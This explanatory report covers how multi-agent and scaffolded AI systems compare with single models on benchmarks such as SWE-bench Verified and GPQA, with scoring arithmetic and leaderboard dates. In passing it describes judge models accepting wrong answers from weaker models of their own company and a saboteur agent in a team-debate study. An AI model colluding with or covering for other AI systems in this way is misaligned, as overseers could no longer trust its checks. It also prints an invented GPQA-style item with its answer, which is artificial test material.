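# How quickly multi-agent AI systems catch up with or overtake the best single models on coding and reasoning benchmarks

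## What is being compared, and what counts as overtaking?

A multi-agent AI system is software that has two or more language models, or several running copies of one model, work on the same task and merges their work into one result. Developers test these systems on the same benchmarks as single models. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring rule. The top scores change often. A laboratory releases a model that sets a record, somebody later matches or beats it by combining existing models, and then a newer model passes the combination. We can measure how fast each step happens from dates and scores, but the answer depends a good deal on which entries we count as single models and which as multi-agent systems, and companies use the words "model", "agent" and "system" in different ways.

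### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text plausibly. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models. Further training turns the model into an assistant, and recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Because a model outputs only text, it needs other software to open files, run commands and return the results when it repairs a program.

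A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, prompts and working loop. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads. This repeats until the model submits a solution. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks syntax, and a search tool. Brand and Denain (2025) write in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o solves 23% of a set of coding tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another scaffold, Agentless.

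A "single model" means one trained model answering or acting alone, in one sequence of steps. On coding tests this includes a plain scaffold, because the model cannot act without one. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks described below, keep a separate list of results for models that are all given the same minimal loop and a command line. If an outside group gets a higher score by putting the same model into a more elaborate scaffold, the result is a scaffolded system, which is still one agent, but its score no longer measures the model alone.

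Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting the places where reasoning happens. A single-agent system has one "reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance controls all perceiving, planning and acting in a single sequential loop. A system that uses tools can still be single-agent, as can one that uses self-reflection, where the model rereads and criticises its own draft, because the criticism happens inside the same loop. Formally, they describe a system by its set of agents *A*, shared environment *E*, communication topology *C* (who can send messages to whom) and orchestration policy Ω (who directs the work and how the outputs are combined). The system is single-agent if *A* has one member and multi-agent if it has more.

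Multi-agent systems use several topologies. Independent agents don't communicate with each other and only send their results to an aggregator. In a centralised system, an orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results. Decentralised agents debate among themselves, and hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with some communication between agents. These topologies require different numbers of model calls. If one agent needs 10 steps, it makes about 10 calls. Four independent agents with 10 steps each make 40 calls, plus one to combine the results. If an orchestrator runs the same four agents for three rounds, they make 120 calls, not counting the orchestrator's own. Kim and colleagues, who compared 260 configurations, cut the steps per agent to keep the budgets equal, but most builders trying to set a record don't equalise budgets.

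An orchestrator is the component, often itself a model, that chooses which models work on a task and combines their output. The pool is the set of models the orchestrator may call.

### How the benchmarks work

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its cases from the public histories of open-source projects, which keep each reported bug, its fix and usually a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The benchmark has 2,294 cases, filtered from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two groups that the model has not seen: those that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and those that passed before and should still pass. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved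 1.96% of the cases.

Some of those tasks were close to impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and threw out any task that even one of the three marked as seriously flawed. This removed 68.3% of the screened tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

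A typical task in the set comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code read a variable before giving it a value. The issue shows the input and the error. The model must find and fix the fault in the library, and the hidden test calls kernS on the same input and checks that it returns the right formula. Most tasks in the set are about this size. Brand and Denain report that, by the screeners' estimates, an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for roughly 90% of them.

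SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, uses SWE-bench's grading method but has larger tasks. The human solutions average 107 changed lines across about four files, against 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 problems from 41 codebases for *SWE-Bench Pro*. They published 731 and kept the rest private, partly to discourage laboratories from training on the answers. Published scores are usually for the public problems.

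One Pro task concerns Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. Its import tool fetched book data from Amazon and a database of ISBNs, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The task comes with a list of requirements that covers four files. It gives the name of a new function, for example, and says that if Google Books returns more than one match for an ISBN, the program must log a warning and skip the book. Hidden tests check for particular names and behaviour, so without the requirements a sound solution could fail just for using a different function name. When Deng and colleagues withheld such requirements, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

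Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the main test with 43.6%. By July 2026, the highest score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a launch announcement that compares many rival models, was 80.3%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

GPQA tests knowledge and reasoning, and needs no scaffold. David Rein and colleagues had specialists write 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. Guessing yields 25%. Skilled people from other fields reached 34% with web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question, while specialists in the right field reached 65%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, as the 198 questions that both checking experts got right and most of the people from other fields got wrong.

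This invented question has the same format, but it is a textbook problem and so easier to look up than the real ones. An electron is in the lowest energy state of a box with impenetrable walls. One wall suddenly moves outward, doubling the box's width. What is the chance that a measurement finds the electron in the lowest state of the new box: (A) 25%, (B) 36%, (C) 50% or (D) 100%? The answer is B. The exact value, 32/(9π²), is the square of the overlap between the old wave function and the new one. The tempting wrong answer, 50%, is the chance of finding the electron in the second state. The grader checks only the letter the model picks.

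GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark appeared. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* at 96.3%, and Vals AI (*GPQA Diamond*) has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. This leaves little headroom, which is the gap between the current top score and the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. That ceiling is usually below 100% because some tasks are faulty; Brand and Denain put the share in SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%. Small leads are hard to interpret when there is little headroom. Each question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a percentage point, so a one-point lead amounts to two questions.

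### One attempt or many: pass@1

Models do not give the same output every time, so a score needs a rule about attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a system solves with one submission per task. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs pass, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. For *k* = 1 this reduces to *c*/*n*. Suppose a model passes a task in 4 runs out of 10. Its pass@1 on that task is 40%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 98%.

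A best-of-*n* system tries to close the gap between those two numbers by generating *n* candidate answers and using a selection method to choose which one to submit. Picking at random from five candidates would leave the score at 40%, while a selector that always recognised a correct patch would raise it to 98%. Real selectors don't have access to the hidden tests and usually score somewhere in between. This complicates record-keeping because the system submits only one answer, so its builders can truthfully report the result as pass@1. Brand and Denain recommend tracking "single-trace" pass@1 instead, which allows one attempt from start to finish, because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

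Testers also run a benchmark several times and average the scores. This reduces noise but does not combine answers, so the average is still a single model's score.

### Borderline cases

The simplest way to get more out of one model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Researchers have not settled how to classify it. Kim and colleagues refer to it in passing as a single-agent strategy, but they count their own independent architecture as multi-agent, although its agents also work in isolation and send their outputs to one place, where the outputs are joined together without a vote. In this report, a vote over many samples counts as a multi-agent system, and so does best-of-*n*, because a vote over 32 samples costs about 32 times as much as a single answer. If it counted as a single model, the single-model record would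 change whenever someone paid for more samples. A fair objection to this classification is that the samples don't divide the work or exchange information, as the members of a team would.

A router reads each question and sends it to one model, whose answer goes straight to the user. GPT-5 in ChatGPT worked this way at its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and hints such as "think hard about this". Only one model works on each question, so a router is not a multi-agent system. It counts as a scaffolded system rather than a single model, because it can score higher than any of the models it chooses from. Suppose one model gets 90% in biology and 70% in physics, and another gets the reverse. On a test split evenly between the two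 subjects, each model scores 80%, while a router that sends every question to the right specialist scores 90%. That lead comes from choosing the right model for each question, so it is not evidence about collaboration. For GPT-5 the distinction hardly matters in practice, since the system card gives results for the underlying models by name.

The hardest cases are the parallel modes that laboratories sell under a model's name. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 alongside Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) calls a model but illustrates with a row of numbered agents at work. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* reports Elon Musk's description of the agents as working independently and then comparing notes. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think generates many ideas at once and revises or combines them before it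 answers. Users choose Gemini 2.5 Pro and then switch on Deep Think with a button. GPT-5 Pro is the GPT-5 reasoning model in a setting that uses computing power for parallel work. OpenAI considered the two close enough that it did not repeat its safety tests for the parallel version.

This report counts all of these as multi-agent systems, whatever the product name, because the companies' own descriptions indicate that more than one line of work goes into each answer. Deep Think fits least well, because Google trained the model specifically to use its parallel paths, so the parallelism is partly a trait of the model and not only of the software around it. Still, a Deep Think answer draws on several lines of thought at once, and a plain Gemini 2.5 Pro answer does not. OpenAI has since made this distinction easier for outsiders to see by giving "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel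 by default, its own column in the GPT-5.6 tables. Ultra scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8% for the same model alone.

Under the rule above, a multi-agent system can overtake a record model on the day that model launches. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 with tools scored 38.6% on this 2,500-question academic test, while the multi-agent Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. Both results came out at the same launch, so the lag counts as zero days, even though nobody outside xAI had caught up. Same-day pairs from one laboratory need a separate tally from cases where outsiders work with models they did not train, because they would otherwise pull every average towards zero.

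Forecasters need to distinguish a single model from a combination of models, because a laboratory needs a training run to produce a new model, while a new combination can appear as soon as somebody has access to the parts. Some people reject this distinction. When the Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu, an orchestrator that customers reach as if it were one model, critics objected that it was not a model. Defenders replied, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Japanese AI Startup's Fugu Matches Anthropic's Fable & Mythos But Sparks Debate* (2026), that large models already contain many sub-models, in a design called mixture of experts. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the "experts" are blocks of one network that the laboratory trains together. A gate inside the network picks a few of them for each piece of text, and together they produce one sequence of steps. None could answer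 a question alone. A better argument for ignoring the distinction, and a reasonable one for buyers, is that customers care about the quality and price of the answer, not how the supplier produced it.

Laboratories do not always explain how they produced a score. If a company publishes a result under a model's name without mentioning a parallel mode, the result counts here as a single model's. This rule probably misclassifies a few multi-agent scores as single-model scores.

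### Beating which model?

"Beats the best model" can mean three things, and announcements often don't specify which. The pool comparison compares a system with the strongest model it contains, which shows whether combining the models helped. The public comparison uses the strongest model available to customers on that date. The frontier comparison uses the frontier single model, which is the one with the highest published score on the benchmark, including models that only selected partners may use. In the invented case below, a system built from models A and B scores 81%.

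| Comparison | Strongest single model | Its score | The system's 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Model A, part of the system | 76% | wins by 5 points |
| Public | Model C, on general sale | 80% | wins by 1 point |
| Frontier | Model D, selected partners only | 85% | loses by 4 points |

All three lines are true at once, and a press release could report any of them. Gaps of this kind occur in practice. OpenAI's July 2026 table for SWE-bench Pro lists its own best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 64.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80%. A team of only OpenAI models could have beaten its strongest member by 15 points and still trailed Fable 5.

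The public comparison is the least stable, because a model's availability can change while its scores stay the same. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic rolled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to revoke foreign access. A system ranked just behind them could then have become the best one available to foreign customers without improving its score. The frontier comparison is also limited, because it covers only published scores, and laboratories have models they have not announced.

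### Measuring the race

An overtaking is the first dated result in which a multi-agent or scaffolded system scores above the frontier single model on the same benchmark. Beating the pool alone does not count. Catch-up time is the number of days from a single model's record score to the first score from another system that equals or exceeds it. Lead duration is the number of days a system keeps the top score before another passes it. All dates are those on which scores became public.

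Suppose that on 1 March a new single model sets a record of 80%. On 20 March a three-model system also reaches 80%. The catch-up time is 19 days, but a tie doesn't count as overtaking. On 10 April another multi-agent system reaches 83% and overtakes the single model, ending its lead after 40 days. On 25 May a newer single model scores 86%, so the second system's lead lasted 45 days. If nobody has matched 86% by 1 July, the new record has stood for 37 days and its catch-up time is still unknown. It would be wrong to record that time as 37 days. It would also be wrong to leave the case out permanently, because dropping unfinished cases keeps mostly the quick ones and makes catching up look faster than it is.

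With enough such histories, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases accepted as comparable are the reference class. Suppose a benchmark has had ten single-model records, two of them less than 90 days old and so too recent to show whether a system overtakes within 90 days. If systems overtook five of the other eight in that time, the base rate is 5/8, or about 63%. Now suppose the current record is 94%, and only four of the eight earlier records were above 90%, where there is little headroom. If systems overtook just one of those four within 90 days, the base rate for this narrower reference class is 25%. These four cases resemble the current one more closely, but with so few of them, one more overtaking would have doubled the rate.

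## Why can a team of agents outscore its best member, and when does it fail to?

A team outscores its best member when the tasks that only the team solves outnumber the tasks that only that member, working alone, solves. Voting, selection, routing, checking and dividing the work can each add tasks to either group.

### Voting

Suppose five models answer a question with two possible answers. Each is right 60% of the time, and one model's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

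10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Five models that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reach 68% by majority vote, and 101 such models would reach about 98%. The calculation for five models counts 10 ways for exactly three to be right and 5 ways for exactly four. If each model is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, so five models at 40% fall to 32%.

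On a four-option test such as GPQA, agents that are right less than half the time can still gain from voting, as long as their wrong answers are spread across the other options. If 40% of votes go to the right answer and 20% to each of the others, a large enough group of voters picks the right one.

When all the votes are samples from one model, the gain from voting depends on how the model's errors are spread over the questions. With enough samples, a model with a 60% chance of answering each two-choice question correctly would approach a score of 100%, while one that always solves the same 60% of the questions and always misses the rest would stay at 60%. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the score rises for a while as samples are added and then levels off.

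Beating the best voter is harder than beating the average one. If one model is right 90% of the time, four others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time because the weaker models outvote the strong one too often.

Independence is also a generous assumption. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* is one of several papers to write down what happens without it. That 2026 paper considers *N* voters who are each right with probability *p*, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' results. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

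*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

As *N* grows, this variance shrinks towards a lower limit of *p*(1 − *p*)ρ, which is zero when ρ is zero. At ρ = 0.5, five voters reduce the variance as much as about 1.7 independent voters would, and a hundred reduce it as much as just under two.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the accuracy that a majority vote approaches as more voters are added. In its model, each voter has a hidden score on every question and errs if the score falls below a threshold. If each voter's accuracy is α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters with 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 64%, which is lower than the accuracy of a vote among five independent voters.

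Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for teams built to set records, which would use the most accurate models. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

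*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote failed because the models shared errors. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that is weak evidence of how much a better voting rule could recover, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 99% of the questions in a four-option test.

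### Selecting among candidates

Suppose a selector chooses between two models' answers. Model A solves 70% of tasks, model B solves 60%, and at least one of them solves 80%. Their successes therefore overlap on 50% of tasks, while only A solves another 20% and only B another 10%. The selector's choice affects the score only on the 30% that exactly one model solves. If it picks the correct answer on a share *s* of those, the team scores 50% + 30% × *s*.

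A selector that always chooses A's answer is right on two thirds of the disputed tasks (*s* = 2/3), and the team scores 70%, the same as A alone. To beat A, the selector must therefore be right on more than two thirds of those tasks. At *s* = 80%, the team scores 74%. Choosing by coin flip gives 65%, five points below A alone.

*SLM-MUX* (2025) combines GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which individually score 50.7% and 51.1% on GPQA. The method draws five answers from each model, takes each model's most common answer, and submits whichever of the two appeared more often. This scored 60.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 73.7%. By the arithmetic above, exactly one model succeeded on about 46% of the questions. To beat Gemini alone, the selector had to choose correctly on just over half of those questions, and it did so on roughly 70%.

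The same two models are unevenly matched on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where GPT-4o scored 73.0% and Gemini 92.1%. Gemini solves nearly all the disputed problems, so a selector has to choose correctly on about 91% of them to match Gemini alone. The combination reached 92.8%. The system used ten answers per question, so both results also include any effect of voting within each model.

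Agreement among answers is a weak signal when a model repeats the same mistake, but on coding tasks a selector can also run the code. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compares selectors on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, writes eight patches for every task, and each selector chooses from the same eight. This separates coverage, the share of tasks with at least one passing patch (pass@8), from the selector's skill at finding a patch that passes. Generating more candidates can only raise coverage, but it also adds wrong patches that the selector could choose.

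### Routing to specialists

A router requires one answer instead of several, but it has to choose a model based on the question alone, so it must be possible to tell from the question which model is needed.

Models with the same average score can differ a lot on individual tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on coding tasks written by experts, but their scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.42 and differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks.

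Most of the benefit of combining models comes from adding the second one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compares ten models on 157 planning tasks in simulated environments. OpenAI's Astra solved 126 tasks, and 137 were solved by at least one of Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A third model brought the total to 140, and the other seven added two more.

The possible gain from picking the best answer to each question varies by test. On business questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the best of three models scored 88.4%, and ideal selection would have scored 92.8%. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports a gap of 3.5 to 27.8 points across three benchmarks at its largest budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For about 10% of its GPQA questions, no model was right at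 any budget, so choosing among the four could not help. The largest of these surveys, *The Capability Frontier* (2026), covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks and estimates that ideal selection would remove 54% of the top model's errors on average at the same cost. That would raise a score of 80% to about 91%.

Ceilings like these are often too high because they include answers that a model got right by luck. If two models each have an independent 50% chance on every question, picking the winner after the fact gives 75%, although neither model is better at anything and a router could gain nothing. *The Capability Frontier* measures this bias. The robot-planning figures come from a single run per model, so Astra might have solved some of the 11 tasks that Gemini added if it had tried again.

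### Checking by a second model

A second model can review an answer and send it back for another try. This works best where checking is much easier than solving. In the puzzle Game24, for example, the player must make 24 from four numbers. One solution for 4, 7, 8 and 8 is (7 − 8/8) × 4, which takes some searching to find but only a few seconds to check.

Hao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning*, built a system for Game24 and two other puzzles. One agent designs a small team for each problem, with roles such as generating expressions and validating them, and all the agents read from and write to one shared workspace. If an agent writes something in the wrong form, the software returns an error message and prompts it again. The system improved on the single model across six language models, most where the single model was weak. It makes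 several model calls where the single model makes one, so extra computing may explain part of the gain.

Most benchmark tasks are harder to check, and an unreliable reviewer can lower the score as well as raise it. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a second attempt at a flagged task succeeds half the time. If the model starts at 60%, the reviewer flags 24 wrong and 6 right answers in every 100. The retries get 15 of those 30 right on average, and the score rises to 69%. If the model starts at 90%, the same reviewer flags 6 wrong and 9 right answers, the retries get 7.5 of those 15 right on average, and the score falls to 88.5%.

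Shared mistakes are a problem here too. In a test from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, models acting as judges gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

### Splitting the work

As a single agent works through a long task, its context (the text it reads at each step) fills up with old search results and error messages. A team can split the task so that each agent reads only what it needs for its part. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares this to a group of computers sharing a job. Teams tend to do better than a single agent on work that can run in parallel, and worse when each step depends on the last. They also share some problems with distributed computing, such as two agents making conflicting changes or all of them waiting for the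 slowest.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (January 2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues tested whether a team of small models could match a much larger one. They used models from the open Qwen3 family with 8 billion (8B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. In the team, an 8B orchestrator plans the work and hands it to three 8B assistants that search the web, run code and read files. The assistants don't talk to each other. They write their results to a structured memory, and the orchestrator reads a compact summary of it instead of the whole history. In the results below, the single models have the same kinds of tools, and both they and the orchestrator reason in writing before they act.

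| Benchmark | 8B model alone | 8B team | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% or less | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team roughly matched a model four times the size of its members. It clearly beat that model only on AIME, by about six problems, judging by the increments between scores. On GPQA, the team was three questions behind.

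Most of the team's gain came from the orchestrator's reasoning. Without it, the team's score on AIME fell to 20.0%, below the 28.3% that the 32B model scored without reasoning. The size of the assistants had little effect. On GAIA, an 8B orchestrator with reasoning scored 23.0% with 1.7B assistants and 23.6% with 32B ones. The short summaries also reduced token use. A single 8B agent with reasoning and tools used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the team used fewer than 12,000.

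The single models had neither assistants nor the structured memory, and a single agent with the same memory might have gained just as much. The models were also small, and beating a 32B Qwen is far from beating the frontier single model.

### What teams lose

An agent can't pass on everything it has read, so it sends the other agents a summary. Suppose one agent investigates a bug and reports that the fault is in the date parser, but doesn't mention that a second function relies on the parser's current behaviour. The agent that writes the fix breaks the second function, and a hidden test that used to pass now fails. A single agent doing both jobs would still have had that function in its context.

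Errors accumulate when agents work in sequence. If five agents in a row each do their part correctly 95% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, the result is right only 77% of the time. Sharing a fixed token budget also leaves each agent with less to work with. If three agents and an orchestrator split 4,800 tokens equally, each has 1,200 and uses some of those on messages.

Discussion can make a team give up a right answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, the team scored 76% and its best member 78%, though at least one member was right on 88.8% of them. The team reached 83% when the researchers told it which member was strongest on each question, information a real team would not have.

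On these benchmarks, the abstract's losses of up to 41.1% are measured against the score a team would get if it were right whenever at least one member was. The teams trailed their best member by two points or less on four of the five benchmarks, which could easily be chance with 100 questions each. On MATH-500 they trailed by 10.5 points.

The transcripts help show what goes wrong. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent had the official answers. That agent argued against moving a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent accepted the argument but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones, even when everyone knew who the expert was. Compromising also limited the damage a saboteur could do.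 These exercises used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are small and now old, so newer models may behave differently.

Software tasks produced the widest gaps. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, November 2025) tested seven agent frameworks on one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the two frameworks it classes as multi-agent, AgentOrchestra and OWL, solved 3% and 10% of tasks, while SWE-agent solved 53% and OpenHands 49%.

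Teamwork is probably not the main reason. AgentOrchestra and OWL lack a tool for writing patches in the format that the grader accepts. GPTSwarm, which Yin and colleagues class as single-agent, lacks one too, and it solved only 5%. The study's second task, finding security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), is a fairer test because it needs no patches. AgentOrchestra and OWL still came last, with 44% and 57%, against 59% to 77% for the others.

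Yin and colleagues blame planners that receive too many messages, contexts that overflow, and agents that accept each other's mistakes, but they didn't test these causes separately. Their labels also don't fully separate single agents from teams. They count Trae, which solved 51%, as single-agent, but its published design generates several patches and chooses between them by vote. SE-Agent has one agent try again with a summary of its earlier attempts, and its score rose from 47% to 54% over three rounds.

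### The comparison by Kim and colleagues

Frameworks differ in their tools and prompts as well as in the number of agents, so Kim and colleagues tried to change only the architecture. Each of their 260 configurations combines a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures (a single agent or one of the four team topologies). They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout and matched the computing budgets. The table shows average scores, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

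| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
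| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

On average, teams changed the score by −0.3%, so whether a team helps depends almost entirely on the task. A question about a merger divides well among agents. One reads the news and regulatory documents, another reads the company's filings, a third looks at the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combines the findings. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third had useful work to do.

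The independent team was the worst on five of the six benchmarks, but that is no evidence against voting, because its agents don't vote.

On SWE-bench Verified, every type of team scored slightly below the single agent on average, but weak models did better in centralised teams and strong models did worse. The three models that scored below 45% alone averaged 20%, compared with about 37% in centralised teams. The six stronger models averaged 68% alone and 58% in centralised teams. Each individual score is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Some of the low scores were probably due to bad luck and would have improved in any new run.

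Kim and colleagues conclude that returns from adding agents fall off once a single agent scores above roughly 45%. Their detailed results on the two coding benchmarks fit this well. In all nine cases where a model scored below 45% alone, at least one type of team did better. Of the nine cases at 45% or above, only GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified improved, from 65% to 70%. The reviewer example would also lead us to expect smaller gains for stronger models, since they have more right answers to lose.

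The threshold is less certain. Teams gained little on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, where single agents score well below 45%, and gained slightly on Workbench, where the single-agent score is above it. In the statistical model, the term for diminishing returns has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 after allowing for correlation between results from the same benchmark. OpenAI's four-agent "ultra" setting also gained three points over a single-agent score of 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the budgets were not equal. So 45% is a rule of thumb for small teams of 2025 models, and a high single-agent score doesn't rule out a gain.

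The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which it puts at 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones, where an orchestrator checks the work. These figures estimate, from token logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, they failed 55.6% of tasks and single agents failed 47.8%. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own in the study's statistical model.

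The budgets were less equal than the design suggests. The settings allow a single agent ten steps but a decentralised team up to 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds. Hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used far more tokens. The larger budgets, if anything, favoured the teams, so their poor results on SWE-bench Verified are harder to dismiss.

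The statistical model predicts scores only modestly well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full version correctly predicted the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer language models, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best.

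## How quickly have scaffolded and multi-agent systems overtaken single models on SWE-bench?

The small teams of agents that Kim and colleagues tested did slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified. But outside developers have often beaten the best available model on that benchmark, mostly by running several attempts or several models and choosing one patch. In late 2024 and the first half of 2025, this usually took them one to two weeks. Since late 2025 they have failed more often, because some new models scored far higher than everything else when they were released.

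The table lists the main results. Scores are for SWE-bench Verified unless marked, and dates are from the leaderboard. "Best model" means the best single model on sale on the entry's date. "Days until passed" counts the days until a model on sale or another outside system scored higher. A dash means the public dates and scores aren't enough to determine the figure.

| Date | System | Type | Models | Score | Best model that day | Days since its score | Days until passed | Run by |
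|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mar 2024 | Devin | single agent | undisclosed | 13.9% (original SWE-bench, sample) | Claude 2, 1.96% | 154 | – | builder |
| Summer 2024 | Aide | multi-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 40.3% (Lite) | – | – | – | builder |
| 29 Oct 2024 | OpenHands | single agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | 7 | 10 | builder |
| 21 Dec 2024 | CodeStory Midwit | best-of-n | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | 60 | 20 | builder |
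| 17 Jan 2025 | W&B Programmer | best-of-n | o1 | 64.6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | 87 | 58 | builder |
| 16 Mar 2025 | Augment | best-of-n | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 | 65.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.2% | 20 | 30 | builder |
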